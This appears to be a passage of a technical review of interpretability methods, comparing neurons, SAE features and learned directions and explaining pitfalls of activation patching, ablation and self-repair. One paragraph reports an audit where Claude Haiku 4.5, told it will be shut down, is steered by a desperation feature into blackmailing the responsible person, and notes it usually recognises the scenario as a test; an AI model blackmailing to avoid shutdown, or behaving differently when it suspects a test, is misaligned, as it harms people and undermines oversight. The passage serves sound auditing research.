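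This could mean that the model doesn't use the direction when it chooses a wager, or that the intervention was too weak to affect anything. A positive control, a test in which the intervention should work, can help distinguish these explanations. Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label the same stories as "realized" or "paper" and compared the probabilities of the two labels. A push of +100 towards "settled" raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12.0%.

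The labels moved in the right direction, but only slightly. Before any steering, the model's accuracy was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Some prompts also contained the instruction to choose a label twice, because the steering program added it to prompts that already had it. The control used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs rather than just the 756 training pairs. Walsh and Barkett therefore treat the control as diagnostic only. They report no comparison with a random direction.

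Without a control that clearly worked, the experiment can't show that the direction has no influence on wagers. The push may have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak push should have had opposite effects when reversed, but a push too weak to matter would leave only noise in both directions. In their measurements, the open and settled versions of the decision stories differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If this figure uses the same scale as the steering, a push of 50 covered little more than a third of the natural gap, whereas Srivastav's best settings before the final layer moved the stream two or three times the natural distance.

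The better evidence for their conclusion comes from correlations rather than steering. Within pairs, the difference between the two versions along the direction barely correlated with the difference in their wagers (0.07) or risk levels (0.001). There may also have been little for the direction to control. Across 25 models, final losses led to higher wagers than small final losses did, the opposite of what studies of people found. These results suggest that the direction carries information the model doesn't obviously use for these decisions, but they don't rule out that some intervention on it could change them.

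### Same meaning, different connections

Two directions that seem to represent the same concept can have different effects, because different later features read them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, A and B, that both respond to the word "green". They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what MLP blocks write to the stream. Both are active in similar middle layers when a model processes a question about the colour of grass, and both raise the scores of words for green. Suppressing B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing A changes nothing.

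The difference is in what the two features connect to. Feature A mostly feeds later features that deal with colour codes in programming, while feature B feeds features that name colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggests that A should matter for questions about colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

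To find these connections, they computed the virtual weights between features and gave more weight to pairs that are often active together. They then tested whether this information helps to predict which feature will work. For each of 10 groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, they had the model Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. The score is

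(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature directly promotes gave 0.446, and adding its downstream connections instead gave 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. The connections clearly hold useful information, but most of the problem remains unsolved, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

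Anthropic also used the method to audit a model's behaviour. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it took to be real. The researchers steered it with several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just talking about it, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail.

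The features that had no effect are a better control than random directions, because they have a similar apparent meaning. However, Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials. Strengthening desperation also isn't the same as removing the model's recognition that it is being tested. The experiment identifies a direction that can produce the behaviour, which gives the developer something specific to monitor, but it doesn't show how often the model would blackmail someone without the intervention.

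## Which works better when neurons and whole vectors are compared directly?

A few studies have tried different units of intervention on the same model and task. This is fairer than comparing one paper's best neuron with another paper's best direction, but most of these studies change several things at once. The methods may also differ in where they intervene in the network, which basis they use, how many units they change or how much training they need, and any of these differences could explain why one works better.

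### One MLP block, two bases

Arora and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to a comparison that changes only the basis. They used four kinds of unfinished sentence. Some are as short as "The parents", while others put a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse. For each kind, they selected circuits using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

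They first scored each unit with integrated gradients, a version of the slope-based estimate described earlier. It averages the slope over ten points between the unit's value on the partner sentence and its value on the original. They kept the units with the highest scores and set each other unit of the same type to its own average.

As mentioned earlier, circuits made of MLP neurons needed about 100 times fewer units than equally faithful circuits made of coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the neurons' privileged basis. An MLP neuron generally writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the output, so preserving one neuron's contribution can take thousands of output coordinates.

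Each neuron inside an MLP block corresponds to one direction in the block's output, so a researcher can make exactly the same change by editing that direction. The result is a reason not to use the output's own coordinates as units, but it doesn't make the inside of the block a better place to intervene than the output.

### A better estimate of each neuron's effect

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. The score is

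score = (activation on the original − activation on the partner) × slope in a simplified model

The simplified model produces the same output as the real one on the given sentence. But when computing slopes, it holds constant the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and part of the nonlinear function in the MLP block.

In Llama, that function is x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The function reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to x. RelP holds σ(x) constant at its current value of 0.218, which makes the slope 0.218. Multiplying that slope by −1.28 gives the correct −0.28.

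RelP also corrects for double counting. An MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the block's input. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by the product's slope with respect to it gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. RelP halves these slopes so that the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. With it, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. MLP neurons kept their large advantage over output coordinates when the researchers selected circuits without using the partner sentences. They ran all the final tests on the real model, so RelP's simplification of the model affected only which units they chose.

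The figure of 200 covers only the MLP blocks' part of the computation, because the attention heads kept running while the researchers ablated the other neurons. It also counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

### Do the neurons do what their labels suggest?

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Arora and colleagues also examined 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, they used RelP to identify 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six categories in another model.

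To test the labels, they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer.

This is good evidence that a few MLP neurons can carry an intermediate step of the reasoning. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose a factor for each group on this one question. The later test on all 50 questions used only the "say a capital" neuron described earlier.

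### Can 64 coordinates beat a whole vector?

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues compared changing a few coordinates in many attention heads with adding a whole vector to the residual stream, using 12 short tasks. Six are extractive, meaning the answer is in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the fruit from a list of words. The other six are abstractive, such as naming a country's capital.

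A model can infer such a task from ten worked examples in the prompt, but usually not without them. The intervention is meant to make the model perform the task without examples.

The whole vector in this comparison is a function vector, introduced by Todd and colleagues. To build one, a researcher finds the attention heads that most affect performance across many tasks, averages their outputs on prompts with examples of the desired task, and combines the averages into one vector. The researcher then adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer instead of giving the model examples.

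Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) works on the outputs of all attention heads at the last token, before the output matrix converts them to the width of the stream. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each coordinate, subtract its average activation on prompts without examples from its average on prompts with ten. Call the difference a′.
2. On prompts without examples, compute the slope g of the right answer's logit with respect to each coordinate, using corrections similar to RelP's.
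3. Rank the coordinates by g × a′, the estimated effect of making the change, and keep the top n.
4. Give each coordinate its own strength s. Repeatedly adjust the strengths to make the right answer more likely, and swap coordinates in or out, while keeping no more than n.
5. On a new prompt, add s × a′ to each chosen coordinate.

Step 4 matters because the estimate in step 3 considers each coordinate separately and assumes that its effect is proportional to the change. Ernst and colleagues found that some of the 16 highest-ranked coordinates for translating English to French in Llama 3.2 3B lowered the logit of the right word. The best strength for one coordinate could also depend on the strength of another in a different layer.

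The table shows average accuracy on prompts without examples. A response counted as correct if its first token was right.

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | Qwen 3 8B, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Function vector, one third of the way through | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Function vector, best layer for each task | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
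| 64 coordinates, without step 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 64 coordinates, full method | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The full method beats function vectors by a wide margin, but much of that margin comes from the optimisation in step 4 (fourth row). Without step 4, all 64 coordinates share one strength, and in Llama their lead over the best function vector shrinks from 0.32 to 0.09 on abstractive tasks and from 0.35 to 0.10 on extractive ones. In Qwen, step 4 accounts for about 60% of the lead.

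Even the remaining lead can't be attributed only to where the intervention is made. DSI chooses coordinates separately for each task, by how much they are expected to raise the right answer, whereas a function vector only averages the outputs of heads chosen across tasks. A test of whether 64 coordinates are better than a whole vector would also need to optimise a whole vector for the right answers.

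The chosen coordinates aren't MLP neurons either, and like the coordinates of the residual stream, they aren't in a privileged basis. The experiment shows that adjusting 64 well-chosen numbers is enough to activate a task, but not that each number has its own meaning.

### Steering open-ended text

A short task has one right answer, but steering usually has to change one property of a longer text without spoiling the rest. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this. It uses concepts from a list of SAE features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answer while still following an ordinary instruction.

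A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others.

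Prompting with a language model's written request for the concept did best, with an average score of 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, scored 0.615. Steering with the difference between two average activations scored 0.239, and steering with an SAE feature scored 0.165.

Methods that steer by adding a single direction to the residual stream scored very differently. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains its direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce suitable text, and it scored 0.543. The direction from a linear classifier scored only 0.098, even though it detected concepts about as well. LoReFT, which learns a more flexible change to the activations than adding one vector, scored 0.741, higher than LoRA. Editing activations can therefore work well, but a simple average is a poor way to choose the edit.

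DSI no longer has a clear lead on this test. Ernst and colleagues tested it on the layer 20 concepts for both models and report results similar to recent dense methods, which change every coordinate of a vector. For these results, DSI changed as many coordinates as the stream has dimensions, 2,304 in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger. It did about as well with 1,024. With 64, its scores were lower but still comparable to the dense baselines.

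Many of the coordinates DSI changes aren't specific to one concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they had steered successfully in the larger model by changing 256 coordinates each. They found that 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of these interventions, so these 81 make up at least a quarter of the average intervention. Perhaps they help to express any concept in text. The rest still carry some information about the topic, since interventions for related concepts shared more coordinates.

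### Were the SAE features badly chosen?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. Language models wrote the labels, which often described particular tokens instead of broader ideas. A good feature with a misleading label would fail the test, because the judge looks for what the label describes.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in posts with and without a given tag. After filtering out rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum and steered with those features.

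On several forums, steering scored about as well as the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues reported, but prompting still did better. Filtering features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features selected for how well they matched a tag usually also steered towards it.

This shows that poor labels had lowered the SAEs' scores, but it doesn't show that SAE features perform as well as LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original test, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new tags, which suggests that simpler concepts account for part of the gain. They also kept only the best matches, so their result shows that good features exist for some concepts, but not that a user can find one for any given concept.

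### Changing one fact about a city

In steering tests, an edit scores well if it adds something to the output. A stricter test is whether the edit can change one variable without changing others. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of tasks that test this.

One direct comparison comes from RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues about the attributes of cities. A model that processes "Paris" needs access to the city's country, continent and language. If a researcher copies only the language from "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris", the model should say that people in Paris speak Japanese but still place Paris in Europe. Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute that should change and half about one that shouldn't, so an edit that changes everything, or nothing, scores about 50%.

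The most successful method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions for a variable that the researcher specifies in advance. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the kind of test it relies on with the digit that people carry when they add. DAS works like this:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, with the carried digit as a variable.
2. Choose a vector in the model, such as the residual stream at the second number after some layer, and start with a few random directions at right angles to each other.
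3. Take two sums, 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The first carries a 1 and the second carries nothing.
4. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the vector's coordinates along the chosen directions.
5. Run it on 17 + 25, replace the coordinates along those directions with the saved ones, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's. If the directions hold the carried digit, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.
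7. Adjust the directions to make the expected answer more likely, repeat with many pairs, and test the result on new pairs.

With directions d₁ to dₖ, each of length 1, the edit in step 5 is

h′ = h₁ + Σ ((h₂ − h₁)·dᵢ)dᵢ

where h₁ is the vector from the run being edited and h₂ is the vector from the other run. For example, take h₁ = (2, 1), h₂ = (0, 3) and the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The two vectors measure 2 and 2.4 along this direction, so the edit adds 0.4 times the direction and gives (2.24, 1.32).

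The alternatives to DAS use ready-made units. The researchers trained a mask, a list of yes-or-no choices, to select which coordinates of the same vector to copy from the other run. They trained another mask to select SAE features, and also tried copying the whole vector. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. "Answer position" is the correct option's place in a multiple-choice list, which the model should represent separately from the option's letter.

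| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent (RAVEL) | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| City's country (RAVEL) | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| City's language (RAVEL) | 63 | 53 | 52 | 46 |
| Answer position (simple questions) | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Answer position (science questions) | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Carried digit (addition) | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

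DAS did best in every row except the last, where no method did better than chance. Gemma may not use a carried digit, or it may represent one in a form that these methods can't find. SAE features were no better than the vector's own coordinates, apart from one point on continents. The researchers used the same kind of trained mask for both, so a difference in training doesn't explain this.

Copying the whole vector fails here because it replaces every variable at once. When the variable was the final answer letter, there was little else to preserve, and at the best layer copying the whole vector gave the expected output every time on the simple questions. When the variable was the answer's position, the same edit gave the expected output 69% of the time, compared with 96% for DAS.

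These results are consistent with those of Arora and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues also call their coordinates "neurons", but the coordinates in the table belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. It therefore makes sense that learned directions have a larger advantage there than among the MLP neurons of the agreement task.

### Single links against whole components

MIB also compares circuits made of individual links with circuits made of whole components. It scores each method by how far its faithfulness is from 1, averaged over ten circuit sizes, so 0 is the best possible score. On the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, selecting links with one gradient-based method scored 0.03, while selecting whole components with the corresponding method scored 0.36. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.01 and 0.28.

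MIB's measure of size favours links, because including a component counts as including all of its outgoing links. If a circuit needs only one of a component's 100 links, including that component still adds all 100 to the circuit's size. Links describe such a circuit more precisely, but the scores measure only faithfulness and don't show that editing links gives better control.

### How much do place, basis, number and supervision matter?

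The table shows what differed in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues: MLP neurons and MLP-output coordinates | Basis | Circuits of neurons about 100 times smaller |
| Arora and colleagues: MLP neurons and SAE features | Basis | About equal with RelP |
| Ernst and colleagues: 64 coordinates and function vectors, Llama | Place, number of units, optimisation | 0.89 and 0.57 (abstractive), 0.98 and 0.63 (extractive) |
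| Ernst and colleagues: DSI and recent dense steering on AxBench | Place, basis, training objective | Similar when DSI changes as many coordinates as the stream has |
| Wu and colleagues: ReFT-r1 and difference of averages | Training | 0.543 and 0.239 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen: SAE features and LoRA | Type of method, concepts | Close on several forums |
| Mueller and colleagues: DAS and selected coordinates, answer position in simple questions | Basis | 79% and 56% |
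| Mueller and colleagues: links and whole components, GPT-2 small | Type of unit, how size is counted | 0.03 and 0.36 (lower is better) |

The choice of layer alone can matter a great deal. In AxBench, steering Gemma 2 9B with the difference of averages scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31, and ReFT-r1's score fell from 0.630 to 0.401 between the same layers. Spreading an edit over many layers helps mainly when the edit is very small. When Ernst and colleagues restricted DSI to a single layer a third of the way through the model, it still worked well with 64 or more coordinates, but with fewer it did much worse than the version spread over many layers.

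None of these studies compares MLP neurons with a direction in the residual stream using the same training objective and the same number of adjustable values, so they don't show which gives better control.

The effect of basis is clearer. Among ready-made units, MLP neurons are far better than the coordinates of the block's output and about as good as SAE features. If a researcher can train directions for a known variable, those directions usually isolate it better than selected coordinates do.

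Counting the units an intervention changes is of limited use because the count depends on the basis. Adding a vector to the stream of Gemma 2 2B changes one direction but usually all 2,304 coordinates. On the short tasks in Llama, letting DSI change as many coordinates as the stream has dimensions, instead of 64, raised accuracy by only 0.01. According to Ernst and colleagues, *Fine-grained activation steering* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting an intervention to a subset of neurons can improve steering.

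Supervision explains more of these differences than the number of units does. Training more than doubled the score of a single direction in AxBench, and optimising the strengths accounted for most of DSI's lead over function vectors. But unlike SAEs, supervised methods need labelled examples of a concept or variable that the researcher already has in mind. They can also find a direction that the model doesn't normally use, because they select for any direction with the desired effect.

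## What do activation patching and ablation measure, and when do they mislead?

Researchers used ablation or activation patching to find or score most of the circuits compared so far. The scores depend on the component, but also on which run researchers change, what they replace the activation with, how they measure the output, and how the rest of the network responds.

### Two directions of patching

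Activation patching uses two prompts. The model shows the behaviour under study on the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one in some relevant way. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see how much of the behaviour disappears. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see how much of the behaviour returns.

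The two directions can give opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this with two logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component C combines them.

| How C combines them | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect | 1 OR 0 = 1, full recovery |
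| A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, complete loss | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect |

Noising components one at a time misses both inputs to an OR gate, and denoising them one at a time misses both inputs to an AND gate. In a transformer, two heads that do the same job in parallel resemble an OR gate, while a head that depends on an earlier head's output resembles an AND gate.

Denoising a component can restore the behaviour completely even when the computation happened elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it detects both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the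 result of the earlier steps.

### The circuit for the two names

Much of the evidence about patching comes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They sorted its 26 heads into seven groups:

- Three duplicate token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name.
- Two previous token heads and four induction heads detect the same repetition, using the mechanism described earlier for repeated text.
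- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, as described earlier.
- Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name.
- Eight backup name mover heads contribute to the answer when the name movers are missing.

Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so the strongest name mover is head 9.9.

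### What should replace the activation?

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on a randomly chosen input. They also use counterfactual ablation, which replaces the activation with its value on a matched corrupted prompt, as noising does.

Replacing a component's output can worsen the network's performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input, and only the harm from deletion shows what the component was contributing. Spoofing inserts misleading information, for example when a head's output from a sentence about Alice makes later heads behave as if Alice were in the current sentence. The inserted value may also conflict with the rest of the network's activity and produce a state that never arose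 in training.

Suppose a component has the value 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network outputs that number. Zero ablation gives an average squared error of (16 + 36)/2, or 26. Mean ablation always inserts 5, so its average squared error is 1. Resample ablation is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. The component only carries information about which of the two cases applies, but zero ablation also removes its average value of 5.

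Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, inserts the constant that does the least average damage on the task. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. In the example the best constant is the mean, but in a nonlinear network the two can differ. No replacement that ignores the input can do less average damage, because even a randomly drawn replacement averages over constants, and none of those does less damage than the best one.

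Li and Janson compared the methods on individual attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the sentences with two names. They measured damage by how far the model's output probabilities moved from their original values.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
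| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from losing information about the input.

The replacement also affects how good a circuit looks. When Li and Janson used mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, they found circuits with fewer links than Wang and colleagues' circuit, and ablating everything outside them did 84 to 85% less damage. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size reduced the damage by only 29%. They conclude that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse under the older methods. This is plausible, but a constant fitted to the task can also supply something that helps on every sentence, such as a general push towards names. A component with a low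 score under optimal ablation therefore does little to distinguish the task's inputs from each other, but it could still help the model recognise the task.

### Choosing a corrupted prompt and a metric

Activation patching can't show an effect for a component that behaves identically on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds components that deal with the language. Neither finds components that only recognise a factual statement about a place.

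The result also depends on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, denoised one head at a time on the sentences with two names. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When the corrupted prompt replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

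Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, as in the causal tracing of facts. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that the noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. They kept this pattern when the names were swapped, with the roles reversed, but under noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after the swap, but only about half of it under noise.

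Using probability as the metric can hide components that lower the score of the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the model gave the right name an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so no head could lower it by more than that. The cutoff for detecting a negative head was −0.027, so probability missed negative name mover 11.10, which had an effect of −0.022. The logit difference detected it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and probability missed both negative heads.

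Probabilities also exaggerate effects near the point where the answer changes. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73%. Raising it by the same amount from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can also mislead. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high score. A patch that damages the model in general may lower that score, which raises the logit difference and looks like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

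### Self-repair

An important component can look unimportant under ablation because later components make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed the name mover heads and found other heads contributing to the right answer instead.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer (its direct effect) and compared this with how much that logit changed when they ablated the layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named the effect after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

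In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost contribution. If one of these layers adds X to the logit, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.3X. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an effect of this size is usually still visible.

But backups account for only part of the 70%. Late MLP blocks often cancel part of what attention layers write. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit and a later MLP block subtracts half of that, so together they add 1. Without the attention layer, the MLP block has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. It looks as if another component has made up for half of the direct effect, but none has. In the Chinchilla model, attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP blocks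 cancelling less.

Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout causes a model to develop backup components. Chinchilla shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text in models from several families and of several sizes, even when they ablated only one head. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the stream vector, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

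change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shrinks the normalisation divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. Normalisation has offset 38% of the 0.5 drop that removing the head would otherwise cause.

Rushing and Nanda also found that a small set of neurons, which varies between prompts, does most of the cancelling in the MLP blocks. Why models repair themselves is still unclear. One speculative explanation is that each layer refines the prediction built up by earlier layers, so later layers naturally correct some of the errors an ablation causes.

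Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for a single head, so researchers can't correct for it by dividing every ablation score by 0.3. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the damage from removing the head, so the model did better without it. Both papers studied models far smaller than today's largest, which may show more self-repair or less.

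### Hidden interactions

Self-repair is one example of a more general problem, which is that a component's effect depends on what the others are doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the researchers prove that noising scores include this dependence. Take an output

y = A + B + 2AB

with A and B both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The output falls from 4 to 0, a total effect of 4. Noising A alone leaves y = 1, so A scores 3, and by symmetry so does B. The scores add up to 6, more than the total effect. Denoising either one alone raises y from 0 to 1, so each scores 1, and these scores add up to only 2. The discrepancy comes from the interaction:

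interaction = y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0) = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2

A component's noising score equals its denoising score plus the interaction, which here gives 3 = 1 + 2. The interaction is −1 for the OR gate and +1 for the AND gate, which is why noising and denoising gave different scores there.

In a transformer, B stands for everything that reaches later layers without passing through the patched component. The residual stream always provides such a bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the bypass changes, and the greatest curvature of the later computation between those values. In the example, if A and B fall only to 0.5, the interaction shrinks from 2 to 0.5. If the later computation is affine (a linear map plus a constant), the interaction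 is zero however large the changes are.

Their measurements fit this account. On the sentences with two names, noising and denoising gave head rankings with a correlation of 0.919 in GPT-2 small when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. When the prompt replaced every name, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The correlation was also low on a task that asks for a year later than a given one, at 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

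The table shows how much the direction matters for five heads in GPT-2 small when the corrupted prompt replaces every name. Scores are changes in the logit difference, and the brackets show each head's rank among all 144.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
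| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising makes one of the name movers look harmful. Denoising makes the S-inhibition and induction heads look almost irrelevant, because information about which name is repeated is of little use when the sentence in the patched run repeats no name. Wang and colleagues had found the name movers by path patching only their direct route to the output, which excludes compensation by later components.

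Interactions also complicate the idea of backup heads. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backups behave like name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that also ablating the name movers barely changed the noising scores of three of those four. Head 10.2, which isn't one of the four, did become more important, with its score rising from 0.05 to 0.31. The two results are compatible because the original study identified the backups by their direct effect on the output, but they mean that you can't predict a head's total effect from the label "backup".

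A researcher can't add up the scores of individual heads to predict the effect of ablating them as a group. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

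Vaidvanathan and colleagues think the sign and size of an interaction can help reveal what a head does, so they don't propose removing interactions from the scores. In this circuit the signs follow the known groups fairly well, but per-head interactions alone couldn't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm, since both kinds can have positive interactions.

### Are these problems worse for neurons or for whole components?

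Pairwise tests require far more runs for neurons than for attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing all pairs would take 10,296 runs per prompt for the heads and about 679 million for the neurons.

Testing neurons or components one at a time misses some of their combined effects. On the task with years, ablating the second MLP block of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum. Researchers can find such cases among the 12 MLP blocks by testing every pair, but with neurons they have to decide in advance which combinations to try.

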